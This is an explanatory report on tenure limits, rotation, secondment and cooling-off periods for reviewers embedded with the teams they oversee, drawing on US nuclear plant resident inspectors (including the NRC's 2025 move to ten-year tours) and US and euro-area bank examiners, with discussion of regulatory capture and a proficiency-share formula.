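# Rotation, secondment and tenure limits for reviewers who work inside the teams they oversee

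## Why reviewers who sit with a team are moved on

An embedded reviewer is someone an organisation stations with a team, or assigns to it continuously, to check its work. Examples include government inspectors with permanent offices at a nuclear power plant, bank examiners who keep desks inside the bank, and internal auditors who cover one division of a company year after year. The host team is the team, plant, bank or client that the reviewer oversees. The central group is the function that employs the reviewer, or to which the reviewer returns. Many organisations that embed reviewers also limit how long each one may stay, because they worry that a reviewer who stays too long will become a weak check on the team.

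Suppose a food-safety agency gives an inspector a desk beside a dairy's control room, instead of sending her twice a year to see clean floors and a folder of temperature logs. One day she notices that the operators have silenced the pasteuriser's alarm because it goes off too often, which no log would have shown her, and she objects before the next batch runs. She can see work that a visitor would have to ask to see, and she can speak up while a decision is still easy to reverse. After a year or two, she knows the plant well enough to tell a faulty sensor from a faulty batch.

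Large banks are supervised in a similar way. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the Federal Reserve's approach in *Large Bank Supervision* (2017). Each of the biggest firms had its own supervisory team. Between formal examinations, the team met the firm's managers, read their internal reports and compared notes with other supervisors, partly to catch new risks early. David Beim, a former investment banker who reviewed the New York Fed's supervision after the 2008 crisis, told the Senate that banks hand over great quantities of data, but a supervisor has to talk to the people involved to learn what the data mean (*Testimony of David O. Beim*, 2014).

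### Capture without bribery

Capture here means that a reviewer comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of the people overseen. Some definitions are narrower. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), on the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, counts only cases where the regulator serves private interests at the public's expense because of something the interested parties did. The wider definition suits embedded reviewers better, because a dairy inspector can become lenient without anyone at the dairy intending it.

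A regulated firm can influence a reviewer without paying them. In its 2017 review, GAO described firms as using financial, social and informational leverage, mostly over decisions that call for judgement, where bias is hard to identify. One such decision is whether a silenced alarm is a serious violation or a housekeeping matter.

Friendship is the most obvious way reviewers come to favour the team they sit with. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter on bank regulation before the 2008 crisis, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) argued that regulators lean toward people they see as belonging to their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. He cites an experiment in a Swiss army officer course, where trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although the platoons had been assigned at random. A posting has much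 the same effect on a reviewer. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new US consumer finance bureau to a large bank. An executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's own regulator, mistaking the employee for one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Shared goals influence a reviewer less visibly. The inspector and the plant manager both want the dairy to run well. After enough joint troubleshooting, the inspector may start to treat violations as problems for the two of them to solve together. Kwak reports that Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, described a similar tendency among bank supervisors.

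Reviewers also depend on the team they oversee for information. Beim thought examiners deferred to banks partly because they needed bankers to explain their strategy, and bankers explain more to people they get on with. He said that examiners who confront bankers usually get only the facts.

The last route is the hope of a job. Beim believed that bright regulators in mid-career all have some hope of an offer from a company they regulate, since large banks pay more than government. This was his judgement from experience, and he offered no measurement. In his 2009 review, he had found timidity toward the banks, which he calls the weak form of capture, where the rules exist but the regulator does not strictly enforce them. He found no evidence that the New York Fed was putting the banks' interests ahead of the public's.

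Dennis Veltrop and Jakob de Haan tried to measure the psychological part of this influence in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (2014), a survey of staff at two Dutch financial supervisors. Staff who had previously worked in finance were more likely to identify with the industry, and those who identified with it tended to perform worse as supervisors. The link with poorer performance was weaker among staff who identified strongly with the supervisory profession. The survey covered former jobs, not years spent posted at one bank, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show that long postings cause it. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that this kind of influence decided an outcome.

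Time affects these routes differently, which is the main reason a limit is hard to set. Friendship and a common outlook probably deepen the longer a reviewer stays. Dependence on the host for information should shrink as the reviewer learns to find things out alone. The hope of a job may have little to do with the length of any one posting.

### The rules and how they fit together

A tour is one continuous posting of a reviewer with one host team. Four kinds of rule govern tours and what happens around them, and people often use the names of these rules loosely.

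| Rule | What it sets | At the dairy |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure limit | The maximum length of a tour | The inspector must leave by the end of her fifth year, wherever she goes next |
| Rotation | A schedule for moving reviewers between host teams, or back to the central group | Every three years the inspectors at the dairy, the brewery and the cannery change places |
| Secondment | A fixed-term loan of a person to another team or organisation, after which the person returns | The agency borrows one of the dairy's engineers as an inspector for a year, then sends him back |
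| Cooling-off period | The time that must pass before a reviewer may return to a former host team, or before a person may review or join a team they have just left or overseen | For two years after leaving, the inspector may neither resume her post at the dairy nor take a job there |

Without a cooling-off period, a reviewer can get around a tenure limit by stepping away for a month and coming back. For that reason, the SEC, the US securities regulator, combined the two in its 2003 rules for audit partners, the senior accountants who lead a company's audit. After a fixed number of years, the partner must leave the client and take a "time out" before returning. In US banking, "cooling-off period" more often refers to limits on future employment. Beim described a law that barred certain examiners, for one year after leaving government, from taking paid work at a bank they had examined. He wanted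 the ban to last three years and to cover all regulators and the whole industry they had regulated.

Two further measures protect expertise. A minimum stay is the shortest time a reviewer can spend with a team before moving, and a handover is a period in which the outgoing and incoming reviewers overlap. An agency could combine a two-year minimum stay, a five-year tenure limit, a month's handover and a two-year cooling-off period, and still fill some posts by secondment.

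Secondments need particular care because the person knows from the start where they will end up. *Management Rotation as a Mechanism to Support Favor Exchanges in Organizations* (Argyres and Zanarone, 2026) models two division managers who can do each other favours at some loss to themselves but cannot pay for them. If one division needs help far more often than the other, the manager who mostly gives has little reason to continue. If the two expect to swap jobs, however, the giver will one day run the division that receives, and so keeps giving, at least when both care a moderate amount about the future. The idea came partly from an interview with a contract manager at a Chinese builder of power stations, who explained why the firm's divisions had few disputes: "you might become my Party A, and I could become your Party B." This is useful to a company that wants its divisions to help one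 another, but in a review the favour is leniency. An engineer who inspects his own dairy for a year and then goes back to work there has a strong reason to go easy on it, which is why some organisations do not let people on loan review the team they came from.

### What a move can gain

Moving a reviewer cuts relationships short. In its 2019 report, GAO gave two reasons why this should help at the OCC. It limits the time that people with authority spend with one bank, and it can deter a bank from trying to win over examiners who will soon leave. The argument is strongest where reviewers are attached to particular people. The Dutch supervisors who identified with finance identified with the whole industry, so moving them to another bank would probably leave that attachment intact. Returning them to the central group for a while, among colleagues of the same profession, looks like a better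 remedy.

A second benefit is the fresh look, which the SEC made the main reason for its audit rules. A newcomer may see what the predecessor had stopped noticing. An inspector who has worked around a pasteuriser alarm for four years may ignore the tape over it because she knows the alarm is oversensitive, while her replacement asks why the tape is there. Sometimes the tape is harmless. A newcomer can also miss problems that only someone who remembers how the plant ran before would recognise. Research reported by CPA Practice Advisor (2020) found no material improvement in US audits after a change of partner.

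Rotation can also change behaviour before anyone moves. A reviewer who expects a successor to read her file has a reason to record what she finds. If the dairy inspector let the alarm pass, a successor with no friends at the plant will read her file in a year's time, and the lapse will be attributed to her. Argyres and Zanarone list better information from employees among the benefits that economists have claimed for job rotation, citing work that includes a study of bank loan officers.

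The effect depends on the reviewer knowing the moving date in advance and leaving a file worth reading. GAO found that examination teams at the OCC did not have to document the internal deliberations behind important decisions and had to delete drafts of key documents, so a successor would have received the conclusions without the arguments. An organisation can also get some of this benefit without moving anyone, by having a colleague read the file. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank regulator, had a process for reviewing the workpapers of departing examiners, but GAO's *Bank Supervision* found that the agency had not fully implemented it.

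### What a move costs

Reviewers who are moved on take knowledge with them. In 2003, GAO considered whether companies should have to change their audit firm every few years. It doubted that this was the most efficient way to make auditors more independent, because of the extra expense and the loss of institutional knowledge. Replacing one reviewer loses less knowledge than replacing a firm, since colleagues and files remain. But much of what the dairy inspector knows, such as which shift cuts corners and which gauge sticks, was never written down.

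Moves also disrupt people's lives. Hosts are often far apart, so a new posting can mean a new town, a new school for the children and a new job for a spouse. Accounting firms told the SEC that they would have to relocate many partners, that clients would pay for it, and that some countries and specialities had few qualified replacements. Frequent rotation may also make it harder for an employer to recruit.

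Rotation hurts oversight most directly by bringing in newcomers, who are weaker reviewers and face a team with years of experience. In 1979 Beim began building a business at Bankers Trust in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange streams of payments. About a year later, New York Fed officials asked him to explain the product, and he spent several hours doing so. He said they left with only an elementary understanding compared with the bankers who traded swaps full time. Every new reviewer starts out in roughly that position and has to ask the host team how things work. Rotation therefore weakens friendships between reviewers and the team, but it makes reviewers more dependent on the team for information, which can also lead to capture. A team that dislikes a finding can also wait for the next reviewer.

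Two quantities help in weighing this cost. Learning time is how long a new reviewer needs to know the host team well enough to work at full effect. For auditors new to a client, Richard Hatfield of the University of Alabama put it at two to three years in Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011). The proficient share is the part of a tour left after learning time:

proficient share = (tour − learning time) ÷ tour

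If the tour is no longer than the learning time, the reviewer leaves before reaching full effect, and the share of the tour spent at full effect is zero. For longer tours the share is 1 − L/T, where T is the tour length and L is the learning time in the same units. Lengthening the tour raises the share by less and less. Each small extension adds about L/T² per unit of time, so doubling the tour cuts the gain from the next extra month to a quarter. If a central group staggers its tours evenly, the share is also the proportion of its reviewers who are proficient at any moment. A good handover raises the share by shortening the learning time.

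The formula covers only expertise. It always favours the longer tour because it has no term for capture, and it leaves out the benefit of the early months, when a fresh look is most likely to be useful. Choosing a tenure limit means weighing the proficient share against a loss of independence that is much harder to measure.

Experience with that choice is best documented in five occupations, which differ enough to be worth comparing. Inspectors at US nuclear plants live near the site they oversee, and their maximum tour has grown from three years to ten. Bank examiners in the United States and the euro area work inside the richest organizations and face the strongest pull from later jobs. Audit partners have a legal term limit, whose effects researchers can test using the accounts of many companies. Loan officers under a three-year rule offer a rare chance to see whether expecting a successor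 makes people report more honestly. Internal auditors show what happens when the reviewers are themselves on loan from the business. AI companies have no such record yet, but they face the same choice wherever safety staff work beside the research teams whose models they check.

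## Nuclear plant inspectors in the United States: from three years to ten

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial nuclear plants in the United States. Since 1978 it has stationed some of its inspectors at the plants. These resident inspectors live nearby, have an office on site and watch the daily work, and they are usually the first NRC staff to look into problems. In late 2024 there were 119 of them at 57 locations, according to *Benchmarking*, an NRC staff comparison with other agencies. The plant is their host team, and the NRC regional office that supervises them is their central group.

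Until the late 1970s, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants. *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* (General Accounting Office, 1983) reports that preparation, travel and paperwork left them about a quarter of their time on site, much of which they spent reading records. Congress worried that a single inspector stationed at a plant might not know enough to oversee all of it, and might lose objectivity through daily contact with its staff. In March 1980 the NRC replied that specialists from the regional offices would support these resident inspectors. To protect objectivity, it chose experienced people, tightened its code of conduct, kept residents in frequent touch with regional supervisors and planned to post at least two of them to every operating plant.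 It also limited each tour to three years.

### The limit and the reasons for it

The NRC has changed its tenure limit for resident inspectors five times. Callan (1997), then the agency's senior staff official, described the history up to that year for the commissioners in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*.

| Year | Maximum tour | Main reason |
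|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | To keep inspectors objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving had become expensive, and the NRC struggled to recruit and keep inspectors |
| 1984 | None fixed | GAO had warned that compulsory moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and experienced people for the NRC's offices |
| Fiscal 1998 | 7 years, phased in | To save moving costs |
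| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling the posts |

Concern for objectivity produced the limits of 1978 and 1988. Every lengthening came from money or staffing.

Inflation and mortgage rates were high when the NRC sent out its first resident inspectors, and the government's relocation payments did not cover the cost of moving. Many left, so in 1981 the agency lengthened the tour to five years and put residents on a higher pay scale. According to GAO, it also reasoned that objectivity had not been a problem so far and that posting two or more inspectors to a plant would reduce the risk. The same two considerations, staffing and an apparent lack of problems with objectivity, came up again in 2025.

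### GAO's case against compulsory moves

When GAO examined the programme in 1982 and 1983, the NRC had a five-year limit but had not yet enforced it, because it feared that many resident inspectors would resign. The NRC estimated that a resident who moved would lose $7,700 on average. It had asked Congress for authority to pay more, but Congress had asked for a study instead. GAO advised the NRC to drop compulsory moves, and its argument was mostly about experience.

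The NRC had already lost inspectors once by ordering them to move. In November 1980 the director of its inspection office reported that 17 per cent of reactor operations inspectors had left within a year, up from 3.5 per cent the year before. Most were regional inspectors who had been told, or expected to be told, to go and live beside a plant. All four former regional inspectors contacted by GAO's auditors said they had quit rather than move. Each replacement needed 18 to 24 months of training. The departures show how people react when an employer orders them into a way of life they hadn't chosen. They are weaker evidence about resident inspectors, who had already accepted that life and might mind a second move less, or might mind it more once their children had settled at school.

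Moving inspectors also means losing knowledge of the plant. American plants of the time had no standard design, and each utility had its own operating procedures. Residents told the auditors that they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant, though the lowest estimate was six months. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in the faults they had recorded early on, which led them to deeper problems. The range is rough because the auditors interviewed 21 residents and did not choose them at random.

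GAO contrasted these costs with limited evidence that inspectors lost their objectivity. The NRC had not found this to be a significant problem. In one case the audit described, a visiting inspector had accepted free tickets to an entertainment event from a utility employee. The NRC suspended him for 30 days without pay and barred him from inspecting that utility's plant. Canada had kept two resident inspectors at each of its plants for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator had identified no potential case of lost objectivity.

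That record is weaker than it looks, because GAO also found that the NRC had only limited means of testing objectivity. The low count shows that scandals such as free tickets were rare, but it is little evidence about leniency, because an inspector who has slowly come to give the plant's engineers the benefit of the doubt leaves no similar trace.

GAO wanted a policy that encouraged moves without requiring them. Managers would decide case by case, weighing an inspector's performance, career and family along with the condition of the plant, since a troubled plant may need either continuity or a newcomer. They would also check inspectors' objectivity directly, using methods that some regional offices had already adopted: a new supervisor for each resident inspector every three years, monthly instead of quarterly visits by supervisors, and occasional assignments of about two weeks at other plants.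 The NRC accepted the advice in January 1984 and stopped setting a fixed length for tours. GAO later closed both of its recommendations as implemented.

Four years later, the NRC's managers settled on five years again. Callan gave three reasons: inspector objectivity, a "fresh and vigorous look" at reactor operations, and a supply of people who would bring plant experience back to the regional offices and headquarters. He did not attribute the change to a lapse by any inspector. GAO had agreed that working at several plants makes a better inspector in the long run, so the two sides differed mainly over whether that benefit justified making moves compulsory. Under a flexible policy, a manager who wants to move an inspector for growing too close to a plant has to defend that judgement about a colleague. A fixed limit moves the inspector without any such accusation, an advantage that neither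 side spelled out.

### Turnover in the 1990s and the seven-year limit

By 1997 the NRC was losing resident inspectors faster than it could train replacements. It typically had 170 to 175 of them, and Callan reported how many left for each destination.

| Fiscal year | Moved to another NRC job | Left the NRC | Total | Share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 11.0% |
| 1995 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 13.5% |
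| 1996 | 19 | 8 | 27 | 15.5% |
| 1997 | 22 | 17 | 39 | 22.3% |

Only one of the 17 people who left the agency in 1997 retired. Ten were senior resident inspectors, who lead the NRC's team at a site, more than had left in the previous three years combined. The five-year limit cannot explain the rise by itself, since it had not changed since 1988 while the total doubled, but it may have contributed. In 1994 residents had complained to a review group about the limit, the cost of moving and their career prospects. The NRC had responded with relocation bonuses of 10 to 25 per cent of salary, but departures kept rising. When Callan wrote, his staff had not yet studied the causes.

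The remaining inspectors were newer to their plants. Between April 1994 and November 1997, the average time at the current site fell from 1.79 to 1.36 years for residents and from 2.33 to 2.13 years for senior residents. These averages measure time served so far in tours still under way, so they understate the length of a completed tour. If all tours were equally long and evenly staggered, the average time so far would be half the full tour. On that assumption, in November 1997 residents were staying a little under three years and seniors a little over four. The actual lengths are uncertain because tours vary and a wave of departures fills the sites with newcomers, which lowers the average.

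Even so, most inspectors seem to have left well before reaching any limit. GAO's audit also found that, of the 32 inspectors whom the NRC posted in the programme's first year, only nine were still at their original sites by 1983, although the agency had not yet enforced any compulsory moves. Fourteen had moved voluntarily to other NRC jobs, three had retired and six had resigned. A higher limit therefore does little to lengthen the typical tour unless the prospect of a forced move puts people off the job.

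The newcomers were also less prepared than the NRC intended. Vacancy notices drew almost no applicants from inside the agency. The NRC often sent trainees to a plant within six months of hiring them, and they finished qualifying on the job.

The limit then rose for unrelated budget reasons. In August 1997 the Commission approved a budget that would save $1.75 million by suspending five-year moves for two years. A footnote suggested that the suspension could also serve as a trial of longer stays. The staff decided to start phasing in seven-year tours in fiscal 1998. Callan told the commissioners in the same paper that the five-year policy appeared to have helped objectivity, but he offered no measurement of the effect. It was not obvious how the trial could show whether inspectors judged a plant less strictly in their sixth and seventh years.

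### How much a longer tour adds

The NRC's limits and GAO's learning times make it possible to work out the proficient share for each length of tour.

| Tour | Learning time of 1 year | Learning time of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 67% | 33% |
| 5 years | 80% | 60% |
| 7 years | 86% | 71% |
| 10 years | 90% | 80% |

Raising the limit from three years to five, as the NRC did in 1981, adds 13 to 27 percentage points to the share of a tour that an inspector spends proficient. Raising it from seven years to ten adds only 4 to 9. If all 119 resident inspectors served full tours on an even schedule, the change to ten years would mean about five to ten more proficient inspectors at any time, but every inspector could stay with the same utility for three more years.

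Those figures overstate how much work is lost to short tours, because the formula assumes that inspectors do nothing useful while they learn a plant. A new resident already knows the regulations and the inspection procedures, can check whether a valve is in the right position, and may bring a fresh perspective. If an inspector who needs two years to learn a plant works at half effect, on average, during those years, the result is the same as for a learning time of one year. The left-hand column then applies, and a five-year tour yields 80 per cent of the work of a fully proficient inspector. The gain from going beyond seven years shrinks to about 4 percentage points.

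However, the patterns that residents described to GAO's auditors appeared only after a couple of years, so an inspector may go on improving after reaching ordinary competence. Learning also takes longer when the posting is a poor match. Most American reactors are of two types, pressurised-water and boiling-water, which differ in how they make steam. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, recalled teaching boiling-water technology at the NRC's training centre to a new employee with 30 years' experience of the other type. Another student did very well in the boiling-water course, and the agency promptly sent that student to a pressurised-water plant. In a survey by the NRC's Inspector General that Lochbaum quoted, 19 per cent of residents did not think that the agency took proper account of expertise and background when assigning people to sites. Better matching would shorten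 the learning time without lengthening tours.

### What the NRC does besides moving people

The NRC has never relied on the limit alone, and its other measures matter more as tours grow longer.

Each resident must spend at least one week a year inspecting at another site. The rule dates from the 1980s, and the current wording is in NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* (2025). Most of the 21 residents GAO interviewed liked the idea of such visits. One said that some inspections are matters of opinion, such as whether a plant is clean enough, and that seeing other plants helps an inspector judge. The other plant also gets a week of inspection by someone from outside. The visits correct an inspector's standards, but they are at best a partial substitute for rotation, because the inspector returns to the same colleagues and nobody new takes over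 the files. The minimum stayed at one week while the longest tour went from five years to ten.

Supervisors in the regional office are the main check on objectivity. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from partiality and also from antagonism towards the utility, as shown by patterns in the inspector's conduct. Under the 2025 rules, supervisors talk with their residents several times a week, watch each one at work at least once a year where practicable, and record a judgement of the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. They have a list of questions to work from, including:

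- Does the inspector independently verify what the utility reports, when appropriate?
- Has the inspector given regional managers an accurate and balanced account of the plant?
- Does the inspector develop issues without a biased reading of the facts?
- How do the plant's staff and managers respond to the inspector's concerns?

An NRC manual chapter dated June 1986, filed with GAO's audit, was more specific about warning signs. Supervisors were to look for language that repeatedly defended or attacked the utility, though they could ignore an inspector's use of "we" when talking about the plant. They were also to look for unexplained changes in the number or severity of violations an inspector found while the plant's performance seemed steady. This last test is the most useful because it compares an inspector's findings with something other than the inspector's own account.

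Other parts of the method are weaker. Under the 1986 chapter, supervisors were to count it in an inspector's favour if colleagues who dealt with the inspector expressed no view about his or her objectivity. Supporting the final decisions of NRC managers also counted as a good sign, so a stubborn inspector with a valid safety concern could look less objective than a compliant one. Under the 2025 rules, managers are to ask the utility whether there have been conflicts over findings. This will bring out complaints about a hostile inspector, but a utility has no reason to complain about a lenient one.

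The rules for supervisors' visits have also become less demanding. The 1986 chapter required a manager to visit every site at least once a quarter, whereas under the 2025 version supervisors are expected to visit one of their sites each quarter. They still talk to their residents by telephone, but on those calls they hear about the plant mainly from the person whose judgement they are supposed to check.

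Two of the remaining measures protect expertise. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual for reactor inspections, sets a minimum stay of four years, up from three in 1997. An inspector who stays four years is proficient for 50 to 75 per cent of that time. The rule limits the agency more than the inspector, who may still leave for a promotion or a voluntary transfer. Managers can also post a successor to a plant up to 12 months before the incumbent's tour ends, which would give a quick learner time to become proficient before the incumbent leaves.

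The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) is a separate manual for the few fuel facilities where the agency keeps resident inspectors. It sets the usual handover at about three months and requires the regional administrator's approval for one longer than six. Audit firms use a similar overlap when a new partner shadows the old one before taking over a client. According to the manual, sudden departures often leave no time for a handover. This is a serious gap because inspectors tend to leave before the tenure limit.

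The NRC also discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees, according to its fact sheet (NRC, 2022), and they must tell their managers about any earlier relationship with plant staff or contractors. In a small town with one large employer, this can cut an inspector off from much of the community, which may be one more reason the posts are hard to fill.

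### Repeat tours

In 2024 the NRC revised its reactor manual to let managers send an inspector to the same plant for more than one tour. Senior managers could approve this even if the inspector had not worked elsewhere between tours. They were to weigh factors such as whether other qualified candidates were available and whether the plant's senior leadership had changed. The agency did not change the flat seven-year limit in its separate chapter on objectivity.

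The conflict between the rules came to light through a complaint. An inspector had completed a tour at one plant, spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the same utility, and then become the resident at a neighbouring plant that the utility also ran. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, found no breach of policy, because the inspector's managers had considered the factors in the new guidance and were entitled to approve the posting. But it found the two sets of rules inconsistent and warned that this could undermine confidence in the NRC's integrity and create the appearance of a conflict of interest. It also noted that one of the inspector's jobs between the two postings had involved dealings with the utility that could have looked like a continuation of the earlier work.

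The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) told Congress in its next report that the agency had resolved the inconsistency by deleting the flat limit from the objectivity chapter and keeping the version that allowed exceptions.

The 2026 reactor manual allows longer tours but is stricter about returning. An inspector should not normally go back to a former plant, and a regional administrator can permit it only with written reasons and after at least four years in other assignments. A neighbouring plant counts as a new assignment only if a different company runs it, so the posting that led to the complaint would now count as a return. The four-year cooling-off period is short compared with the tours it separates. An inspector could spend ten years at a plant, four elsewhere and another ten back at the plant, or 20 of 24 years with the same host. Under NRC guidance, residents at fuel facilities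 should not normally return at all, even after a job elsewhere.

### The ten-year limit

The staff proposed the longer tour in SECY-25-0042, dated 21 May 2025 (NRC, *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2025*). Commissioner Hanson voted for it on 12 June. He wrote in *Recommendation to Increase Resident Inspector Tour Length* (2025) that having to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill and to keep filled, and he did not mention objectivity. The Commission's secretary sent the staff its approval on 16 September in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). The purpose was "to address the continued difficulty in staffing resident inspector program positions." The Commission also opened the job to physical scientists as well as engineers, and told the staff to let residents telework full time for up to three years after a tour so that they would not have to move immediately.

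At a meeting in June 2025, NRC officials said the agency expected to lose about 10.8 per cent of its staff that fiscal year. It had frozen hiring, and posts in the resident inspector programme were among the few exceptions.

According to the Inspector General's account, NRC staff discussed the importance of inspectors' objectivity and concluded that existing safeguards were sufficient to detect any loss of it during longer tours. That conclusion was about supervisors and their checklists, not about how inspectors behave in their eighth or ninth year, and the seven-year limit had left the NRC few such inspectors to study. The agency therefore adopted the ten-year limit because of staffing difficulty, relying on safeguards it had not tested over tours of that length.

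At the Commission's request, the staff had also compared the resident inspectors with employees at other agencies, and concluded in NRC's *Benchmarking* that none of those agencies was concerned about objectivity. The closest match was the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons sites and has ten resident inspectors. In 2022 the board dropped its tour limit because it judged that keeping the posts filled mattered more than any concern about objectivity. At the Department of Energy, most of the staff who monitor the department's own facilities stay at one facility for their whole career.

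This comparison supports the decision less than it seems to. The other agencies' lack of concern does not show that their inspectors stay independent, and the Department of Energy's staff oversee sites that their own employer owns. The department has no tour limit, yet it also had trouble filling its posts and hired contractors to complete the work, so a limit cannot be the only cause of such vacancies. Food inspectors at the Department of Agriculture have no limit either, and most move to other jobs in the department after four years.

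The NRC added the new limit to its inspection manuals in June 2026. *Change Notice 26-024* (2026) replaced the reactor manual on 3 June, with effect from 1 July, and the fuel-facility manual followed on 29 June. Both now set a maximum of ten years, twice the five-year limit for US bank examiners. The fuel-facility revision also added the yearly week at another site.

*Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) gives an early view of the safeguards. Of its 17 measures of how well the NRC's reactor oversight was working, twelve were green, two yellow and three red. One red measure was "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". Judging by its name, it tracks whether residents get experience away from their own plants, so a red rating does not mean that inspectors had become biased. Aird attributed the rating to the government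 shutdown in the last quarter of 2025 and expected it to return to green in 2026.

The explanation is plausible, since the shutdown also delayed inspection reports and left routine inspections unfinished. But it exposes a weakness in ten-year tours, which are supposed to be safe because residents have outside contact. Under the NRC's shutdown rules, residents stay on duty at their own plants while regional inspectors stop most of their visits, so outside contact shrinks just when the resident is the only inspector regularly on site.

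Staffing was rated yellow because seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent of full staffing during the year. Aird noted that this was better than in previous years. The Commission approved the ten-year limit only in September, so most of the improvement probably had other causes.

Under *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024), NRC regional offices already report how long resident inspector posts stay empty, why residents leave, how many have exceptions to the maximum or minimum tour, and how many are serving a second tour at the same plant. Departing residents can fill in a survey whose possible reasons for leaving include not wanting to move away and believing that managers put the industry ahead of safety. In the memorandum, Safford asks the staff to assess how the 2025 changes affect recruitment and retention, but not whether longer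 tours affect what inspectors find, although the records of violations by inspector and year would allow at least a rough comparison.

Meanwhile the Commission has reduced the number of outsiders who visit the plants. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records its approval in March 2026 of a smaller inspection programme. After extra training, residents will take over some inspections from visiting regional specialists. One team inspection, which checks how utilities find and fix their own problems, will take place every three years with two fewer members, and an engineering team will come every three years instead of annually. In 1980 the NRC had offered support from regional specialists partly to answer Congress's doubts about relying on residents. With fewer visits, oversight of a plant will depend more on the judgement of inspectors who may now stay for ten years. The Commission has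 told the staff to assess the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes within 24 months of issuing its new reactor licensing rules.

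## Bank examiners in the United States and the euro area

The NRC's tenure limit covers every resident inspector, because the person who walks the plant each day also writes up what is wrong with it. At a large bank, examiners on a standing team collect the evidence, but managers in a regional office can change what the agency tells the bank. US regulators require the leaders of these teams to rotate after five years. Since 2024, GAO and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have disagreed about whether the regional managers should rotate too.

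### How a standing team works

Three federal agencies share the supervision of American banks. The OCC supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined its system, along with the holding companies that own banks. The FDIC, which also insures deposits, supervises the remaining state-chartered banks, most of which are small. At the end of 2019, according to GAO, the FDIC supervised about 64 per cent of US banks but only 18 per cent of bank assets.

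Examiners visit a small bank every 12 to 18 months. They go through a sample of loans, write a report and leave. For a large bank, the regulator assigns a team that works only on that bank all year. The team picks the riskier areas in advance, examines them one at a time and writes to the bank after each. Once a year it issues a report with ratings from 1 (best) to 5 for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, plus an overall rating. An overall rating of 3 or worse usually leads to an enforcement action.

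Some examination teams work inside the bank and others work from the regulator's offices. Both are embedded reviewers because they are assigned to the bank continuously.

Under the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), each of the largest US banks has a dedicated supervisory team, while five other programmes handle capital, liquidity, governance and controls, recovery and resolution, and monitoring across all of them. Staff come from several of the regional Reserve Banks and from the Board in Washington. A liquidity specialist who works across the banks sees how several of them handle the same problem, and can tell when one team has grown used to something the others would question.

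The Fed kept its staff manuals for supervising large banks internal until December 2025, when it released the first one, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed publishes staff manual for supervision of large banks* (2025). Its staff are now revising the manuals to fit new operating principles, which also affect supervisory work across banks.

### Who has to move

The OCC rotates the examiner in charge of a large bank every five years to promote objectivity, cross-training and wider expertise. The Fed generally applies the same limit to its "central points of contact" in the programme for foreign banks and for large domestic banks below the top tier. The FDIC's examiner in charge of a large bank serves five years and must then stay away from that bank for at least 24 months. At a small bank, an FDIC examiner may not lead more than two examinations in a row. The FDIC put this rule in writing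 in 2019, having previously relied on a mostly informal practice.

An FDIC examiner who alternated five years at a bank with two years away would lead its examinations for about 71 per cent of the time, the same proportion that a resident inspector would spend at one plant by alternating the NRC's new maximum of ten years with four years away.

The FDIC's five-year rule covers employees whose main duty is continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining an institution, and whose job requires routine dealings with the bank's staff and a presence on site. The wording is close to that of the one-year federal ban on taking a job at a bank one has examined, which applies only to a "senior examiner" with the same kind of lead responsibility and routine contact. People not covered by the rotation rule will therefore tend not to be covered by the ban either. FDIC officials told GAO that the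 examiners in charge of large banks are generally the only employees who meet the legal definition of a senior examiner. Only four people subject to the ban left the agency between January 2017 and June 2019.

| Role | Contact with the bank | Power over the result | Rotation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC examiner in charge, large bank | Leads the team all year | Leads the examination and takes part in decisions on findings | 5 years |
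| Fed central point of contact, large or foreign bank | Lead contact all year | Comparable lead role | Generally 5 years |
| FDIC examiner in charge, large bank | Leads the team, with a presence on site | Drafts findings and ratings | 5 years, then at least 24 months away |
| FDIC examiner in charge, small bank | Periodic examinations | Drafts findings and ratings | Two examinations in a row |
| FDIC case manager, large bank | Main point of contact, with occasional visits | Reviews findings and ratings and can change them, with approval | None |

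### The dispute over case managers

A case manager works in one of the FDIC's regional offices and is responsible for a portfolio of banks. Before an examination, the case manager advises on what the team should look at. Afterwards, the case manager reads the draft report, checks whether the evidence supports the ratings, and can change a rating after discussing it with the examiner in charge and getting approval from regional management. The case manager also reviews the bank's reply and records when the bank has fixed a problem. At a large bank, the case manager coordinates all the agency's communication with the bank.

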